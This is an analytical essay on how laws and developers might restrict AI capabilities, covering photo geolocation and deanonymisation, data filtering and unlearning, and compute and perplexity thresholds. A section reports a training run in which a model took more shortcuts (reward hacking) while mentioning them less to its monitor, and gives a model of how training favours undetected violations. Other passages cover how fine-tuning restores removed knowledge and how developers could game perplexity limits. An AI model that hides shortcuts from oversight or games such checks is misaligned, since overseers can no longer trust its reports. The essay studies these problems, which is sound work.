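Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested how well models could locate 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometre of the true location and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents a picture. Accuracy also depends on how the user asks. GPT-5-mini placed 7.6% within a kilometre when asked a simple question and 17.0% with the researchers' more elaborate method.

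Geolocation accuracy also depends heavily on the type of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images like those on social media.

When a victim's name is already public, revealing their location can be as dangerous as identifying a stranger. In 2019, before any of these models existed, a stalker found a Japanese singer's home with the help of reflections in her eyes in a selfie.

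### What each kind of ban would cover

A rule on faces, a rule on biometric data and a rule on identifying people would treat these methods differently.

| What the model does | San Francisco's face ban | Biometric-data law | Ban on identifying a particular person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names someone from a face | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Infers age, income or home town from posts | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered until the details single someone out |
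| Links an anonymous account to a name | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Links two anonymous accounts | Not covered | Probably not covered | Doubtful if nobody learns a name |
| Finds where someone took a photograph | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the place reveals who it was |

San Francisco's ban applies only to city departments. The exception that lets them keep phones with face unlocking would probably also cover a chatbot they bought to draft letters, as long as nobody used it to recognise faces.

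It is uncertain whether biometric law covers the first row because in Illinois a developer could argue that a general model does not scan face geometry. Arguing that writing style is biometric would do little to bring the two rows on accounts under biometric law, because Lermen and colleagues' software relied mainly on what people said about themselves, and details such as a person's job or favourite film are not biometric characteristics.

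Other privacy rules fill some of the gaps. As Staab and colleagues point out, the GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person, including location, so a European company that profiled forum users would need a legal basis. California law treats data that locate a person to within 1,850 feet (564 metres) as sensitive, and Luo and colleagues took their threshold from this rule. But they describe the rule as covering data from a device, so it might not cover a guess based on the trees and road signs in a picture.

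None of the studies measured whether anyone turned to these methods because a model had refused to identify a face. Often the methods wouldn't work as substitutes. A detective with a picture of a stranger, for example, has no posts to analyse. Someone who wants to unmask an anonymous critic may have hundreds of posts but no picture, so a rule against recognising faces doesn't affect them.

### Legitimate reasons to identify someone

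A legislature could ban the whole function by forbidding the use of AI to identify, profile or locate a person without consent. That would cover every row of the table, but it would also stop much useful work.

Journalists work out where photographs were taken to check whether events happened where people say they did. The investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on its own holiday pictures in 2025, and GIJN republished the trial as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only one to recognise a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model, and its "Thinking" version put the beach in France. Columbia Journalism Review found that models could give fact-checkers useful clues, but that one wrong conclusion often led to others. It also asked the models to identify the person who had taken each picture.

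Fraud investigators do much the same as Lermen and colleagues when they check whether a new marketplace seller is a swindler the site has already expelled. The family of a missing man might ask a chatbot where he took his last photograph. Neither the investigators nor the family could expect to get the person's consent.

Inferring personal traits can also protect people. OpenAI estimates the age of ChatGPT users from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, according to Biometric Update. A ban on inferring personal traits from behaviour could prohibit this, and the company might then have to ask more users for the selfies or documents it now uses as a fallback.

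Ordinary searches also complicate a ban on identifying people, because people often ask who said or made something. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists speaker identification among the risks OpenAI evaluated for GPT-4o, a model that can listen to speech. ConductAtlas, which compares companies' policies, quotes the resulting rule, under which the model should refuse to name a celebrity who says a random sentence but should name Abraham Lincoln if anyone recites "four score and seven years ago". A rule against identifying people from audio would have blocked both answers, so OpenAI limited the refusal to identifying people by their voices.

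### Why a general-purpose model makes the choice harder

A company that sells face searches can vet its customers and log every search, because each search has the same purpose. A chatbot's provider gets the question "where is this?" from journalists, stalkers and tourists sorting old pictures, and usually can't tell them apart. A stalker could get around a legal exemption for journalism by claiming to be a journalist.

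Suppose that a provider receives ten million questions a month about people or places, and that one in a thousand is malicious. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious questions and 2% of the harmless ones would block 9,500 malicious questions and 199,800 harmless ones, so more than 95% of its refusals would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but Luo and colleagues met the same problem when they instructed models to protect locations. The models refused too many harmless questions and still answered risky ones.

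Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block account matching, since each step looks like normal summarising, searching or ranking. A provider that banned those steps would lose most of its product. Training the knowledge out of the model would be just as indiscriminate, because a visitor hiring a car in Melbourne needs to know the same fact that revealed the commuter's location.

Some protections apply to posts and photographs instead of the model. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit the automated collection of users' posts. Shi and colleagues built a tool that changes small details in a photograph before its owner shares it, so that the scene appears to be somewhere else. The tool reduced the share of pictures that Gemini-3-Flash placed within a kilometre of their true location from 25.7% to 3.8%. It can't protect pictures that are already online, and it would mislead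 a fact-checker as well as a stalker.

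## What remains after a capability is removed from a model

A law could go further than a provider's rules for its customers and require that a model lack a capability. Suppose a legislature wants to stop general chatbots from diagnosing diseases. A technique-based ban would forbid developers from training chatbots on medical texts. A function-based ban would forbid chatbots that diagnose diseases by any means. An output-based ban would forbid chatbots that give users a written diagnosis, but a chatbot could still recommend the right drug without naming the disease.

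Developers have four main tools for complying: filtering the training data, unlearning, refusal training and filtering the output. Each fits some of these wordings better than others.

### How the four tools work

Data filtering removes texts on an unwanted topic before a language model is trained. The developer finds these texts with a word list or a classifier. Filtering out medical texts satisfies a ban on training with them, except for any that the filter misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering an effective measure against some undesired capabilities. Developers of biological models already use it. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the model Evo 2 exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

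Unlearning removes specific knowledge from a trained model. The surest method is to train a new model without the relevant data, but this is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model. One of these, called RMU, trains the model to produce random internal signals for text on the unwanted topic while keeping its signals for other text unchanged. If this works, the chatbot can no longer diagnose diseases, as the function-based ban requires. The developer can check this only by testing, and a test may miss some way of getting a diagnosis.

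In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of forbidden requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with useful answers. The model keeps its medical knowledge but learns when not to use it. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a study of Google's models, measures two mistakes that can result: refusing harmless requests that look harmful, and answering harmful ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that safety learned this way can be fragile, because later training on unrelated tasks may accidentally weaken it.

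An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. It suits an output-based ban and leaves the model unchanged, but it works only while the developer controls access to the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) considers such restrictions largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

| Tool | What the developer changes | Ban it fits best | What remains in the model |
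| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data filtering | The training texts | Technique-based | General skills, and whatever the model can work out from other texts |
| Unlearning | The trained model | Function-based, as far as tests can show | Possibly traces of the knowledge |
| Refusal training | How the model answers requests | Output-based, for requests it recognises | The knowledge |
| Output filter | What reaches the user | Output-based | The knowledge |

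Developers often combine safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes safety training, a standing instruction that reminds the model of the company's safety policy, and filters on what users type.

### Removing information and suppressing an output

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that "unlearning" can mean either removing the influence of particular training data from a model or suppressing particular content in its outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other, though policymakers have sometimes hoped that unlearning could do both at once.

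Suppressing information doesn't remove it, since a model that declines to repeat a phone number may still contain it. An output filter would therefore probably not satisfy a law that required a company to delete someone's data from the model.

A model may still produce content that its developer has kept out of the training data. If a developer deletes a phone number from the data and retrains the model, the model may still produce that number because it has learned from other entries what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on openly licensed images. These included no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, but they did include holiday photographs in which he appeared. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse, CommonCanvas can draw a character that a court might find substantially similar to Disney's.

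Generalisation explains both cases. A model is useful because it combines patterns from many sources into answers that appear in none of them, and the same process can rebuild something that a developer left out. Bogen and colleagues also describe a user who supplies a few public facts about a woman whose records the developer has deleted. The model may still infer her state of health because it has learned from the records of similar people.

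Developers could respond by deleting more. To stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, they could remove every copyrighted picture of him, but photographs of children in Halloween costumes would remain. They could also remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure, but the model would then be unable to draw much else. No natural boundary separates the first deletion, which removes too little, from the second, which removes far too much. Developers could instead suppress the output with a filter, but the filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so the product as a whole would still contain information about him even if the model did not.

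The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar argument about computers. Engineers know how to build a general-purpose computer, but not an almost-general-purpose one that runs every program except the forbidden ones. The operations that a computer uses to play a film can also copy it. Bogen and colleagues also make a comparison with personal computers, which people can use to commit fraud or write a Broadway musical.

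The comparison with computers is imperfect because a computer runs any program perfectly once someone supplies it, whereas a model may handle a subject badly if its training data didn't cover it. Bogen and colleagues' argument is also about guarantees, which a law may not require. The European Union's ban on sexual deepfakes, for instance, requires adequate safeguards. It therefore matters how much of a capability survives in practice and how hard it is to restore.

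### A model trained without certain biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could protect an open-weight model even after someone trains it further. It used fairly harmless facts related to biological threats as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage, and only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. The classifier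 labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless, which suggests how over-inclusive a word list can be. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The standard multiple-choice test could overstate what the models knew, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

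The team then trained the models further on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives the team tested. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

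O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of what the models had already been trained on, is not very much. They think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, since making the original test and its collection of papers cost over $200,000. But they say nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such material relates to the result.

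Filtering did much less when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they had lost the facts but not the ability to read, which no filter aimed at biology would remove.

A document in the prompt is a functional equivalent for knowledge removed from the model, in the same sense that the term is used for people. It is a better substitute if the user already has the document or the chatbot can find it by searching the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may then add little, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is weaker when the model would save someone weeks of reading and combining sources.

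A second safeguard, circuit breaking, partly closed this gap. It trains the model to scramble its internal processing of text on the unwanted topic, so models trained this way could no longer use the summary properly. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore worked better together than separately, though no combination withstood every test.

A model's ability to use supplied information may even help a company that keeps control of the model. The company could offer everyone a model without the sensitive knowledge and give trusted researchers access to a database containing that knowledge. A ban with an exception for hospitals or laboratories would be easier to implement this way than by training two models.

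### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data suits the removal of precise facts found in a small share of documents, such as how a certain virus behaves. It seems less suited to removing tendencies, such as writing abusively. Earlier researchers found that models trained on data containing less abuse were sometimes easier to provoke, possibly because they learned less about what to avoid.

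*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained on pictures from which a classifier had removed everything it judged unsafe. In tests, 16.6% of their outputs were still unsafe. To check whether this was due to the synthetic training pictures, the researchers repeated the experiment with 1.5 million filtered pictures from the web, and the figure was 23.1%. Further training on only safe pictures raised the original 16.6% to 25.3%. The European Union suggests cleaning training data as one safeguard against sexual deepfakes, but these results make it a poor choice as the only one.

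Nobody knows how far the same problem extends to dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether a model can develop an unsafe capability from harmless data that a filter lets through. A larger model might need less information to do so, and a filter that is adequate for today's model could then fail for a later one.

### Filtering words instead of documents

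In the strongest follow-up so far, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of closely related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities because their models were too small to have any worth measuring.

The researchers' main change was to filter tokens instead of whole documents. If a news article about indoor farming contains one sentence on salmonella, a document filter has to keep or discard the entire article, while a token filter removes only the medical words. In the most thorough version, they replaced those words with a blank marker and trained the model to ignore the gaps.

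At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap in computing power widened for both methods as model size increased, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The models mostly produced nonsense when asked about common health problems, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

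Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method. At the largest model size, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much further training after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models needed less further training in proportion to their original training with every method, although unlearning weakened faster with size. A larger model may therefore end up further behind in the filtered subject but need relatively little further training to catch up.

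Models kept ignorant of medicine by token filtering could still recognise medical questions well enough to refuse them. After the same refusal training, they refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering worked because the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. Relying on that distinction also limits the method. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a law that banned advice on only one of them would require something more precise.

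In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interspersed ordinary training on filtered data with training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, regaining normal medical ability then took more than 20 times as many medical tokens as after filtering alone. Resistance to relearning still isn't guaranteed, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even complete filtering doesn't by itself determine how easily a model can learn the subject later.

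These experiments support a more limited conclusion than hopes for unlearning or Felten's comparison might suggest. A developer can make a general model much worse at a subject, and cheaply if it acts before training. A technique-based ban on certain training data could therefore achieve a good deal, but a function-based ban would also have to deal with users who supply the missing facts themselves.

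### Penalising a shortcut and losing sight of it

Developers also shape behaviour with rewards and penalties, and here a model can seem to comply without doing so. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

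Google reported an accidental experiment on substitution in October 2026, when it presented its safety work on Gemini 4 Argon (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

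As a rough estimate, if the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89 and took 11 without mentioning them. If the 26% rise in signs means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 by the end, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall is much larger because it counts words, and a model can mention a shortcut briefly instead of discussing it at length. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have wrongly concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

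This resembles what people do after a ban in one important respect, which is that the pressure was applied to an observable proxy for the real target. People can still get the effect of a drug by other means when the law only lists specific molecules, just as the model could still take shortcuts when only its written reasoning was penalized.

The model kept taking shortcuts but wrote about them less. This isn't substitution in the usual sense, because it didn't adopt another technique. A closer human parallel is an investigator who uses facial recognition and conceals it by leaving it out of the case report.

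A drug producer reads the schedule and looks for a molecule that isn't on it, but a model in training doesn't need a plan or any knowledge of a rule. If answers that take a shortcut without mentioning it happen to score slightly better than answers that describe it openly, training makes unmentioned shortcuts more common. The figures therefore don't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

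*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general model of the incentive, in which an agent is rewarded for completing its task and penalised when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule whenever the gain from doing so, *g*, is greater than the expected penalty, *p* × *f*, where *p* is the probability that the monitor catches a violation and *f* is the penalty. With a gain of 35 and a penalty of 100, a monitor that catches half of all violations deters them, because the expected penalty is 50. If further training makes violations harder to detect and *p* falls to 20%, the expected penalty falls to 20 and training favours violations again.

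The same calculation applies to a police officer who weighs an illegal face search against the chance of being caught. That chance depends mostly on auditors and colleagues, whereas a model whose monitor reads the model's own account of its work may find it easiest to lower *p* by leaving something out of the account. Baum argues that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive, so more training can make a model less safe.

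Google has better evidence of cause than most studies of people, including those of police departments, which rarely allow such a clean comparison. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. But the run with the penalty was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

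A developer that tries to train a banned capability out of a model by penalising discussion of it may reduce the discussion without reducing the capability, and make its own tests less informative.

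## Legal and proposed limits on the most capable AI models

Keeping medical or virological knowledge out of a model does little to limit its general ability, which may include helping to build a stronger model. A legislature that wants to limit general ability has to specify which models are too capable. The main laws in force do this by the amount of computation used in training. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based on how well a model predicts text. Two members of the US Congress want to ban the capability itself, which they call superintelligence.

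Computation and prediction are proxy thresholds, measurable quantities that a law or agreement uses in place of the capability people fear. With any proxy, developers may find ways to raise the capability without raising the quantity.

### Counting the operations in training

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

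California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers of models above it must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law forbids training a large model, but both give developers a reason to stay below the thresholds.

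A common estimate of the computation is

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold, though few users could tell the two models apart.

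The estimate counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Many models are divided into parts and use only a few at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token would also get an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴, although it would usually be more capable than a model with 100 billion in total.

The advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be tested. An auditor can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

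### Capability that the count can miss

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations. Reinforcement learning after the main training run can also add a lot of capability with relatively little computation.

A third method adds computation when someone uses the model. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 50,000 tokens of reasoning from the 100-billion-parameter model take about 10¹⁶ operations. That is roughly a billionth of the model's training computation, which makes it practical for a hard question. The training count includes none of it.

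In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to models that reason while in use. Later measurements support the warning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models.

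Developers have also learned to get more ability from the same amount of computation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, some of these models advanced the state of the art. Unless McCandlish left out later training that California counts, some of the most capable models of 2026 were not "frontier models" under California law. The EU threshold probably still covers many of them.

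Counting training computation can also catch models that are not the most capable. OpenAI spent heavily on pretraining GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If it was, a rule based on computation would have been stricter with GPT-4.5 than with the smaller model, despite GPT-4.5's weaker coding.

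These examples don't show that any developer changed its methods to avoid a law. Distillation makes models cheaper to run, reasoning makes them better at mathematics and code, and efficient training saves money, so companies had good reason to adopt all of them anyway. The thresholds increasingly miss models they were meant to cover, mainly because the technology has changed.

### Repairs to the compute thresholds

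Legislators foresaw some of these problems. The AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release as training computation, and its recitals mention fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. If the developer in the example spent another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. California also counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes a developer makes to an earlier model.

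The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let developers estimate computation from either the hardware or the model's design, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so a developer just under the threshold can't be sure which side it is on. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so a short but effective round of extra training may not trigger those duties.

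Distillation is harder to deal with. Counting synthetic data toward a model's training compute includes the operations that the large model used to write its answers, but not obviously the much larger number used to train it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and also any model distilled from one of them at a cost of more than $5 million. To apply the distillation clause, a regulator would need to know which model's answers the developer had used.

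Another fix is to make the threshold easier to change or override. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure without a new Act, and can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk based on test results, number of users and other criteria. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

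None of these laws counts the computation used to run a model toward its threshold, and it is hard to see how they could. That amount varies by customer, so the same model would be above the threshold for a drug company and below it for a student. Regulators could instead require developers to test a model with as much computation as a wealthy customer could buy.

With these repairs, a compute threshold works somewhat like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which help inspectors decide where to look but don't define a weapon. It works much less well as the whole definition of a ban, since a developer could then lawfully build a dangerous model by training it efficiently enough to stay under the threshold.

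### Limiting how well a model predicts text

A limit on how well a model predicts would account for efficient training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported his company's measurements and proposed perplexity as a shared measure. He regards a language model as essentially a predictor trained on a very large amount of data, and most other techniques as ways of using the intelligence that this training produces.

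Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*wᵢ*))

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *P*(*wᵢ*) is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the ones before it. Suppose the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens in a three-token text. Their average (geometric mean) is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a lower loss also means better prediction.

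If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the computation, a compute threshold will allow models that used to need ten times as much computation, but a perplexity limit will be as strict as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to computation because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

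OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they don't specify the limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

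### Ways to game a perplexity limit

Under a perplexity limit, a developer would want its model to score badly, which is easy to arrange. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives some tokens a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score.

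An auditor would catch that trick at once. The paper expects subtler versions too, and cases where nobody could be sure whether the developer was cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at a time, or to train it on data that happen to worsen its score. The paper suggests that auditors read the training code and data, and try to bring out hidden ability by training the model a little further.

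A model's perplexity also depends on the size of its vocabulary, as *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, points out. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 400. If the first divides the page into 200 tokens and the second into 250, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.6, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem if everyone also used the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble.

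A score can mislead even when it is obtained honestly. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models. For example, suppose model A answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly but gives each right answer a probability of only 51%. Its perplexity is 1.96. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 20% on the tenth, so it gets one question wrong, but its perplexity is 1.19. Lower perplexity is better, so model B scores better despite its mistake, because perplexity rewards confidence in right answers as well as being right.

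### Whether a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, developers can game it very easily, and he predicted that limiting it would push them to substitute more reinforcement learning.

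His evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index of general capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differed in loss by no more than about 0.002, yet o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked it and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

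The index is Anthropic's version of the research group Epoch AI's index. It combines many tests into one score by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group, most of the tests in Anthropic's version are internal, so outsiders can't easily check the scores of a competitor's models. The low score for GPT-4.5 is consistent with its reported weakness at coding.

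These figures are good evidence that reinforcement learning can be a functional equivalent of better pretraining, but weaker evidence of what a limit would cause, because the developers made all these gains without one. A company that already does as much reinforcement learning as it finds worthwhile would do more under a limit only if the limit freed money, chips or staff for it. A limit probably would free them, since pretraining uses a great deal of all three.

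The capability that the switch could preserve depends on the returns to spending on each kind of training. Suppose a developer starts with a budget of 2 units and spends one on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning. Each doubling of spending on either adds 5 points of capability. Without a limit, the developer keeps dividing its budget equally. Under a limit, it reuses its existing pretrained model and spends its whole budget on reinforcement learning.

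| New budget | Points gained without a limit | Points gained with a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 30 | 20 |
| 64 | 50 | 30 |

At first, the developer can fully make up for the limit by putting the whole budget into the method that remains. After that, each fourfold increase in the budget adds 20 points without the limit and 10 with it. On these invented numbers, Kaplan is right that developers would switch, but the limit still halves the pace of progress in the long run.

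The limit would slow progress more if reinforcement learning eventually stopped helping without a better pretrained model. But Larsen and colleagues see a plausible danger that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

Kaplan also thinks the substitute is more dangerous, because heavy reinforcement learning may make a model more likely to act against its developer's intentions. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Such training also went wrong at Google, which accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. But developers can look for and fix faults in practice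 environments, so the added risk would depend partly on how much of the freed money they spent checking those environments.

Lorica notes that developers could also spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues add that others could steal these unused discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit loosened. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too. Even so, they judge a perplexity limit better than none, because it would delay progress and developers could amend it as problems came up.

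Kaplan's criticism applies most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and himself listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. Their proposals are closer than headlines about a failed speed limit suggest. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results.

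If developers adopted a perplexity limit, their accounts could show whether Kaplan was right. If so, reinforcement learning should take a larger share of their computation after the limit than before, and that share should grow faster than at companies that hadn't adopted the limit.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that names the capability it would prohibit. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

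According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either of two definitions. The first covers systems that show, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

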